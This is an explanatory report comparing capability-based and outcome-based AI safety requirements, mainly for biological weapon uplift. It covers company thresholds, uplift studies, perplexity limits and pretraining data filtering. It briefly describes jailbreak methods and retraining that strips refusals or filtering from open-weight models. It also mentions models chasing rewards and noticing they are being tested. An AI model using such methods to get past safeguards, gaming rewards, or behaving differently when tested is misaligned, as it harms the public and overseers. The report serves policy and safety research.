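# Specifying AI safety requirements by capability removal or by desired outcomes

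## What capability requirements and outcome requirements ask for

An AI safety requirement is a condition that a developer must meet before or while offering an AI model to others. These conditions appear in statutes, government orders, and companies' published policies. They take two main forms. Under a capability requirement, a model must lack a specified capability or stay below a specified level of it. Under an outcome requirement, the developer must keep a specified harm, or the risk of it, below a specified level, but can choose how to do so.

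Both forms are aimed mostly at frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability then available. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the term a narrower meaning for regulators, limiting it to highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its first example was a model that lets a non-expert design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons. The definition covers models that "could" have such capabilities because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a new model can do. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no model deployed at the time had reached that point. Two years later, several developers could no longer rule it out for biology, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by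 more than 100 experts.

### How a model gets its abilities, and who can reach them

A frontier model is a neural network, made of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and the weights largely determine what the model produces from a given input. Developers set the weights by training. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers don't enter a list of abilities, and the model learns about virology in the same way as cookery, from what people have written.

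Developers later train the model on worked examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones. This teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and improves its mathematics and programming.

A capability is something a model can do when competently prompted, given tools or further trained, whether or not it normally does it. For example, a model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, but explains it when someone rewords the question, has the capability. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, and weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless.

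A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that a capability leads to harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Classifiers have trouble with biology because so much of it is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading developers, points out that the knowledge a model needs to help with vaccine development could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. A classifier strict enough to stop that person will sometimes block a vaccine developer's harmless request, which is called a false positive.

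Users also attack safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past them. Bengio and colleagues describe jailbreaks that put the request in Morse code, ask in a language that is rare in the training data, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Many leading models now resist most known jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones, and one project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

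Getting around the safeguards on an open-weight model doesn't require such clever methods, because anyone can download its parameters, run it and retrain it. The download doesn't include the developer's classifiers, a modest amount of further training can remove the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### From weights to harm

The chain from a model to real-world harm has four links: the model's weights, the deployed system, what users do or fail to do with that system, and the harm itself. The deployed system is the model plus everything the developer builds around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. For a biological weapon, many steps separate a user's conversation with the system from the harm. The user still has to acquire equipment, obtain regulated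 materials and carry out difficult laboratory work. A company that sells synthetic DNA may screen the order and refuse it, and health authorities may contain an outbreak early.

A capability requirement applies to the model's weights. If competent testers can get the forbidden ability out of the model, it fails, even if a filter or DNA screening is in place downstream. An outcome requirement applies to what eventually happens in the world, so every safeguard between the model and that outcome counts towards meeting it.

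Open-weight release changes this picture, because the developer loses control of the second link. It can no longer filter, monitor or close accounts. A developer that has to meet an outcome requirement for an open-weight model is left with few tools other than changing what the model can do, and the two forms of requirement come close to being one. (Theft of a closed model's weights has the same effect.)

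*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates hazards, which are possibilities of future harm, from harms, which are negative effects that have happened. It argues that fixing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm, because harm comes from how people, institutions and machines interact. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, after which the failed levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. This is a fair objection to treating a capability requirement as sufficient, but it also raises a problem for outcome requirements. If the harm depends on DNA sellers and hospitals as well as on the model, a developer who has to keep the harm below a limit is partly responsible for things it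 does not control.

### One hazard, written twice

Take the hazard that Anderljung and colleagues listed first, help for an untrained person trying to make a biological weapon. As a capability requirement it might read:

> The model must be unable to give an untrained person working instructions for making a biological weapon, whatever prompts, tools or retraining anyone uses within stated limits of effort.

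As an outcome requirement:

> Releasing the model must not raise the yearly chance that an untrained person makes and uses a biological weapon by more than a stated amount, compared with the chance without the model.

The second wording limits added risk, where risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This limit is called a risk threshold, and putting a number on it is a separate problem. The closing comparison matters because one more release may add almost no risk if an equally helpful model is already free to download. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can each add an acceptably small amount of risk and together add a great deal.

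A model can easily meet the outcome requirement and fail the capability requirement. Suppose a model has learned enough virology to write the instructions, but the developer keeps the weights secure, runs good classifiers, checks the identity of biology users and closes suspicious accounts. The model may then add very little danger, but it still fails the capability requirement because the ability remains in its weights. Something close to this happened in 2025, when several developers could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices and released them anyway, with stronger filters. They would have had no grounds for release under the capability requirement.

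A model can also meet a capability requirement and still fail an outcome requirement. Suppose a developer has removed weapon-making knowledge so thoroughly that no tester can get working instructions from the model. The model can still teach general laboratory technique, explain why a cell culture keeps dying and help set up equipment. Biology students need this help, but it also lowers one of the barriers that have kept untrained people from succeeding at making weapons. If enough people try, a small improvement in each attempt can exceed a limit on total risk, even if the model stays within any ceiling on its ability.

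The two kinds of requirement also call for different measurements. Checking a capability requirement means measuring the model's own best performance. Bengio and colleagues report, for instance, that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Checking an outcome requirement starts with uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available. Researchers estimate uplift by giving one group a model and another group only the internet. They usually use harmless stand-in tasks, since a study of real weapons work could break national law or an international treaty.

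*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices in this way on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets where experts had been scored using the internet alone. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using models, so a test of the model alone would have overstated what these novices could do with it. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information, which is a reason not to assume that a safeguard achieves the desired outcome merely because it exists.

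Even so, a fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based tasks does not mean a fourfold gain in the chance of an attack, and nobody in that study did laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that biology benchmarks test factual knowledge and short digital tasks, so they do not show whether a novice can get expert help from a model or apply it over weeks of work. For that reason, its researchers ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Such a trial measures performance one step closer to the harm, but the remaining steps still have to be estimated.

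### Removal, blocking and thresholds

Capability removal means making the model itself unable to do something dangerous. The developer can filter material on the dangerous subject out of the training data, or try to erase the knowledge from the finished model by further training or editing, which researchers call unlearning. Blocking, which people often describe as removal, leaves the capability in the model and uses refusals, classifiers or access rules to stop users from reaching it.

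Refusal training causes most of the confusion between removing a capability and blocking it. It changes the weights, as removal does, so a Frontier Model Forum brief classes it as a "model-level" measure. But the same brief does not count it as capability limitation, because it alters surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability intact, so targeted retraining can undo it. A measure is therefore better classified by whether a determined person can get the capability back than by whether it changed the weights. By that test, some unlearning is also blocking, because the knowledge returns after retraining on a small dataset or the model infers it from related facts.

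A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop release. The developer breaks the rule only if a model crosses the threshold and the developer then fails to do what it promised. Most company safety policies use conditional commitments of this sort.

All of these rules can mention the same ability in nearly the same words, so it helps to apply them to a single case, a closed model that could write the weapon instructions but has filters that successfully block them.

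| Type of rule | Example wording | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model must be unable to give the instructions. | Fails |
| Blocking | Users must be unable to get the instructions from the service. | Passes |
| Threshold | If the model can give the instructions, the developer must add stated protections before release. | Passes if the filters are the stated protections |
| Outcome limit | Release must not raise the chance of an attack by more than a stated amount. | Depends on the risk that remains |

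A drafter who writes "the model must not provide" such instructions has left it open whether the first row or the second applies.

### What a rule names and how detailed it is

How precise a requirement is doesn't depend on whether it names a capability or an outcome. For example, "The model must lack dangerous biological capabilities" is a very vague capability requirement. The outcome requirement "The added risk of an attack causing more than 1,000 deaths must stay below one in a million a year" is precise, whether or not anyone can check it.

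*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements on a spectrum from principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as that a developer must fine-tune its models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues would start with principles under close supervision and add rules as knowledge grows, partly because they think regulators are currently better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. This advice applies to both capability and outcome requirements.

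A requirement that names a result in enough detail can be hard to distinguish from one that names a method. The Mercatus Center cites a US court's remark, in a 1988 case against General Motors, that a standard requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark differs little from one requiring the vehicle to have lights.

Scholars of regulation classify rules by how much they leave to the firm. Prescriptive regulation specifies the actions a firm must take or avoid. Performance-based regulation specifies a result and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Lazer define it in *Management-Based Regulation*, directs a firm to carry out a planning process aimed at a public goal and gives it flexibility in how to reach that goal.

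Capability requirements and outcome requirements are both performance-based. A developer told that its model must lack an ability can still choose between filtering the training data, unlearning and building a weaker model. By contrast, an order to delete virology papers from the training data would be prescriptive, and a duty to write and follow a plan for biological risk would be management-based. Capability and outcome requirements differ in what they target. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* distinguishes rules aimed at one component of a problem, or one pathway to it, from rules aimed at the problem itself. A capability requirement is the first kind because the model's ability is one component of the problem, while an outcome requirement targets the attack itself.

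Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that either fixed design standards or uniform performance tests can work for AI as a whole, and prefer the management-based approach. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast, and that a rule fixed on one feature misses other routes to the same harm. For example, a ban on racial variables does not stop a model from learning to discriminate by zip code. They make an exception for narrow uses, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can be given the same test as any other brake. Help with biological weapons falls between general and narrow uses. A regulator can name the specific hazard it is testing for, but the model is general-purpose, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might help.

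## Defining the capability that must be absent

Anyone drafting a capability requirement has to name the capability, and can do so by subject matter, by task or by test score. For help with biological weapons, the three versions might read:

- **Subject:** The model must have no knowledge of how to grow, alter or spread the pathogens on a stated list.
- **Task:** The model must be unable to help a person with a general science degree make a listed pathogen, if that person could not have made it with a search engine.
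- **Score:** The model must answer no more than a stated share of the questions on a stated virology test correctly.

The same model can pass one of these and fail the other two, so a developer will care a great deal which one the requirement uses.

### Subject matter

Companies mostly define the dangers their safety policies cover by subject. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as an AI system rapidly improving itself. Every member company's policy covers at least two.

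A whole domain is too broad to prohibit, and adding a level of skill doesn't narrow it much. The Forum quotes Meta's example of an ability that a biological weapons scenario would require, "PhD level proficiency in biology". Meta reasonably uses the phrase to decide when a model needs closer examination. But requiring that a model lack this proficiency would rule out any model good enough to help with drug research. OpenAI's o3 would probably have failed that requirement in 2025, given its virology results.

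Defining the capability by a list of pathogens leaves most biologists unaffected, but it still affects the vaccine developers, doctors and vets who work on those pathogens. The list also omits much of what an untrained person needs to learn, such as how to keep a culture alive or work out why an experiment failed, because this knowledge isn't tied to a named pathogen. And a developer could technically comply by deleting every document that mentions a listed name and reporting how many it deleted, even if the model can still infer the answers from related material.

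Training a model to refuse is an easier way to meet some definitions. Microsoft's 2025 framework puts a model at its lowest CBRN risk level if the model "does not respond to queries" about developing and delivering such weapons, or responds only with public information. Read literally, this includes a model that has all the relevant knowledge but has learned to refuse. Microsoft also commits to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing, so it presumably intends something stricter. But if a statute copied only the definition of the lowest risk level, refusal training would be enough to comply.

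### Task

Most companies write their thresholds as tasks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reproduces their wording. A task definition has to specify who the model is helping, what that person could then do, and what the help is compared with. The companies specify these details differently, even for recognisably the same danger. The table combines METR's excerpts with the Forum's account of the comparisons.

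| Company and level | Person helped | What the person could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (policy version 2.2) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Create or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it | A fixed 2023 baseline |
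| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | A medium-skilled person, such as one with a science education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Tools available now, including open-weight models |
| Meta, Outcome 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows | Existing tools, including other frontier models |

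The comparison in the last column can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose that a free open-weight model already gives novices as much help as a new closed model would. The new model would reach OpenAI's High level because it provides a lot of help compared with the tools of 2021, but it would stay below Microsoft's and Meta's levels because it adds nothing to what anyone can download today. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without comparable protections, but only if it can confirm that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

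The names of the levels don't match either. Microsoft rates a model as Critical if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI rates similar help for novices as High, and reserves Critical for models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. If a law required special measures for "critical" capabilities but let each company define the term, two companies with equally dangerous models would have different duties.

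Google DeepMind's wording combines capability and outcome. The capability level it defines depends on "expected harm", so someone has to estimate how many people would try to use the model for an attack and how often they would succeed. Testing the model alone can't provide those estimates. A drafter who chose a capability requirement to avoid estimating real-world harm would still have to estimate it.

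A task definition can rule out more legitimate uses when testers replace the forbidden task with a harmless one. The forbidden task itself seems to affect few legitimate users, since no vaccine developer is trying to make a weapon. But one of Meta's scenarios describes low-skilled groups who can "consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols", and a model that made this possible would also be excellent for teaching a laboratory course.

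A definition that names particular users or stages does not cover help given to other users or at other stages. OpenAI found that its o1-preview and o1-mini models could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. A rule limited to novices would not cover that help. OpenAI's High level covers help only up to the creation of a threat, while Anthropic's wording also covers deployment.

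A developer can most easily claim compliance by disputing what the qualifying words mean. OpenAI asks whether the assistance is "meaningful" and Anthropic whether the model can "significantly help". Under either wording, developers could disagree about whether the fourfold gain in Zhang's study is large enough to count, since it came from computer-based tasks. A developer that runs its own trial also chooses the participants, the time limit and how much coaching participants get in using the model, and a short trial with poorly coached participants will tend to find little effect. A drafter can prevent some of this by putting numbers in the rule, for example that access to the model may increase by no more than ten percentage points the share of participants who complete a stated protocol within eight weeks.

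### Test score

A test score leaves less to argue about, and regulators prefer measurable criteria. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define "measurable" tiers of risk based mainly on model capabilities. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other developers. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while the science is young.

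Limits based on test scores go out of date quickly. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. A rule barring models that score above 90% would have allowed GPT-4o, at 88.7%, and barred GPT-4.1, which scored only 1.5 points higher. With so little room left above 90%, scores could not then have distinguished a slightly better model from a vastly better one.

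A biology test has the same weakness, and it also flags the wrong models. A tutoring model that knows the textbook well will exceed the limit even if it is useless in a laboratory, while a model that can guide someone through weeks of failed experiments may stay under it because the test consists of short questions.

A score limit also reverses the usual incentive in testing, because the developer now wants its model to do badly. The developer can test the model without tools, use a clumsy prompt, or train it to get the test questions wrong. Public question sets such as WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, are especially easy to game. The remedies are secret questions, outside testers, a duty to elicit the model's best performance, and regular replacement of the test. Each makes it harder for a developer to predict whether its model will pass, and that predictability was the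 main attraction of using a score.

Scores are better used as evidence. When Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it ran uplift trials with novices, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on LAB-Bench, an open benchmark. A rule can similarly use the subject to set its scope, use the task to state what must be absent, and list tests whose results count for or against the developer without deciding the case alone.

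### The argument for naming precursors

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that prohibiting AI that causes a catastrophe, without defining the banned capability, would fail. The post is about proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some of these proposals define AGI as whatever companies develop that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that a regulator would have nothing to enforce until the extinction had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce the ban.

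The law should therefore prohibit precursors, meaning the abilities that make the catastrophe possible. The post suggests autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, but only as examples. It adds that precision matters more here than in ordinary law. Courts can tolerate a vague line between murder and manslaughter because a mistake doesn't end civilisation. Companies facing a vague AGI ban would do what multinationals do with tax law and comply with the wording while defeating its purpose. If safety researchers don't supply a precise definition, the lawyer expects policymakers to use whatever is easiest to measure, probably the computing power used in training.

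The argument works against a rule that applies only after a disaster, but not against every outcome requirement. A regulator can refuse permission to release a model because its estimated risk is too high, before anyone dies. The phrase "could lead to human extinction" is seriously flawed because it includes neither a probability nor a way of estimating one, but "systematic deception" is just as vague until someone writes a test for it.

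Some of the legal precedents in the post support its argument better than others. Export control supports it well, because supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whether or not anyone misuses it. EU product liability does not, because a manufacturer is liable without fault but only once a defect has caused damage. In the nuclear example, the thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium are quantities that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency use to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect. The lawyer describes them as limits that treaties ban countries from crossing, but countries can lawfully hold far more under inspection. The closest equivalent for AI would be a capability threshold that triggers scrutiny, rather than a rule that the capability must be absent.

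Plutonium also differs from a skill in that few people need it. Autonomous replication, as METR describes it, is a model's ability to copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and earn money to keep going. A company whose AI agent runs its servers wants the first two abilities, and a company whose agent sells things wants the third. A model that can't reason about false beliefs would be bad at deception, but also bad at detecting fraud or writing a detective novel. The overlap between useful and dangerous skills is even worse in biology and cybersecurity, because people have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

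One response is to prohibit a combination of capabilities. Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs to cause severe harm along a given path. Ordinary products may have some of these capabilities, but fewer will have all of them, so a rule against the full set bars fewer useful models. But each capability added to the set gives the developer another way to avoid the rule. If the rule prohibits a combination of five capabilities, a model with four is lawful, and a user may be able to supply the fifth with other software. The drafter should therefore test the model together with tools that an attacker could easily get, and leave out of the set anything those tools can do.

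### Limits on overall ability

All of these approaches assume that someone can list the dangerous abilities beforehand. A limit on overall ability doesn't require such a list. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, so the proposal doesn't permanently rule out any ability. To pass each successive threshold, a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards.

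Altman and Brockman think the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers give it a passage it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens,

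perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Lower loss is better, so a limit on ability is a minimum loss.

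The proposal builds on *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist from eight days earlier. The essay argues that most of what AI can do comes from training a very good predictor, and that other techniques mainly harness the result. OpenAI measured log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. At a log-perplexity of about 0.76, a model began solving open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models.

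Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he admitted OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for a general limit, since a list of forbidden abilities can't include one that nobody has thought of. But a general limit holds back all abilities at once. Pachocki associates levels below 0.8 with advances in both cybersecurity and mathematics, so a limit there would have delayed the theorems as well as the hacking.

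Models could also reach such a limit quite soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

### Anthropic's reply

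Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection is that loss describes a model only as it is at the end of pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks and can make it far more capable without changing the pretraining loss.

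The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

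A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that reasoning step by step raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, and OpenAI never proposed to use perplexity alone, so Kaplan's figures don't refute the proposal as written. They do show that OpenAI would have to rely heavily on the "other evaluations", and it has not said what those are.

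Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. One way is to change how text is divided into tokens. The better model gave the three-token passage above a probability of 1/8, for a perplexity of 2. If its developer had divided the same text into two longer tokens, the perplexity would have been the square root of 8, about 2.8, and the model would have looked weaker without losing any ability. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this, but a developer could still game the choice of test material. OpenAI's figures come from its own codebase, and a developer could keep similar code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also cites differences in training data and in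 how companies divide text into tokens as obstacles to comparing laboratories.

Another worry is that if the limit worked, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or behave in other unintended ways. Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated misalignment ratings, which were lower, and so better, for larger pretrained models, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He concedes that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this evidence. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also worries that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

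The lawyer on LessWrong expected policymakers to use computing power as a substitute, but it has turned out no better. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less, including some frontier models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵, and that McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do.

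Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability scores taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. OpenAI likewise wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model. But its proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as Reuters noted in a report cited by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). To turn either company's idea into a requirement, a drafter would have to define another task by stating which forbidden actions the model must try to hide, from which monitor, and how often it may succeed.

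## Keeping a dangerous capability from being learned

To meet a capability requirement by filtering the training data, a developer has to filter it before pretraining starts, because filtering it later means retraining the model.

Several frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful material out of their pretraining data. But as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it or how they checked that the filtering worked. The public evidence therefore comes mostly from experiments on models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

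### Filtering out whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch to see whether filtering could keep them ignorant of what they call biothreat proxy knowledge. These are facts related to biological weapons that are harmless enough to use in research. Their filter has two stages:

1. **Word search:** A language model drew up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program checks every training document against the list and keeps any document with fewer than two of the terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this point.
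2. **Classifier:** A small language model, trained on 198,184 example documents, reads what is left and estimates how likely each document is to contain the target knowledge. The developer discards documents that score above a set threshold.

Because the word search takes little computing and clears most of the data, the classifier needed only 0.83% as much computing as training the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents (its recall), but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision).

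The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in a final stage with more high-quality and specialised text. One model trained on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word search flagged, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. Another model had the same filtered pretraining data, but the researchers used the classifier in the final stage, which removed only 4.96% of the documents there. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

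O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP question set, which has four options per question. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model scores each answer separately and can't compare the options. The filtered models performed at chance on the harder version. On the ordinary multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, lowered scores further. Filtering caused no observed loss of ability on unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

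Filtering showed its advantage when the researchers attacked the models by retraining them on the same 24,453 documents for 10,000 steps (rounds of adjusting the weights), or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues put their resistance at more than ten times that of earlier safeguards. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

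The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers say that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many thousands. The researchers think good training documents would be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. That is a reasonable guess for an amateur, but much less reassuring about a state or a well-funded group. A capability requirement that covers retraining "within stated limits of effort" should therefore state limits on the attacker's data and expertise as well as computing time, because a limit of two processors for a day would test very little.

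The models were also weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they did no chatbot training. Nobody tested whether the models could guide a person through laboratory work, and they would have been poor at it with or without the filter.

### Putting the information back

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped them from using it, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

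This matters for compliance because a capability includes what a model can do with tools. A model that was never trained on a virology paper but can find one online and explain it may fail a requirement that it would pass without web access. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could read the paper without the model's help, so the model adds little. That is true for an expert, but a novice may need the model to make sense of the paper. The experiment doesn't settle this, because its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. They tested whether a model could find an answer in the text, but an untrained person struggling with a laboratory protocol needs more help than that.

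The same weakness could be useful for a closed model, because a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted user logs in.

Developers have taken filtering furthest in models that work with genetic or protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers then retrained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, because no unfiltered copy exists. A frontier developer will normally have the same problem, since it won't pay for a second full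 training run to measure the filter's effect. It can report how much the finished model knows, but can only estimate how much more the model would have known without filtering.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering training data by document means either losing the useful text around a dangerous paragraph or keeping the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the unwanted tokens. Their models were too small to show real weapon-related abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

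Labelling is the difficult part, because the word "virus" can appear in a passage on influenza or one on computer security. Rathi and Radford first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They picked out 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. Labelling a whole training set this way would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier that needs less compute and reads the text on both sides of each token.

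They then compared two ways of withholding a token. In loss masking, the model reads the medical words as context but is never trained to predict them. In removal, a blank marker replaces the words, so the model never sees them, but the surrounding sentence becomes less coherent.

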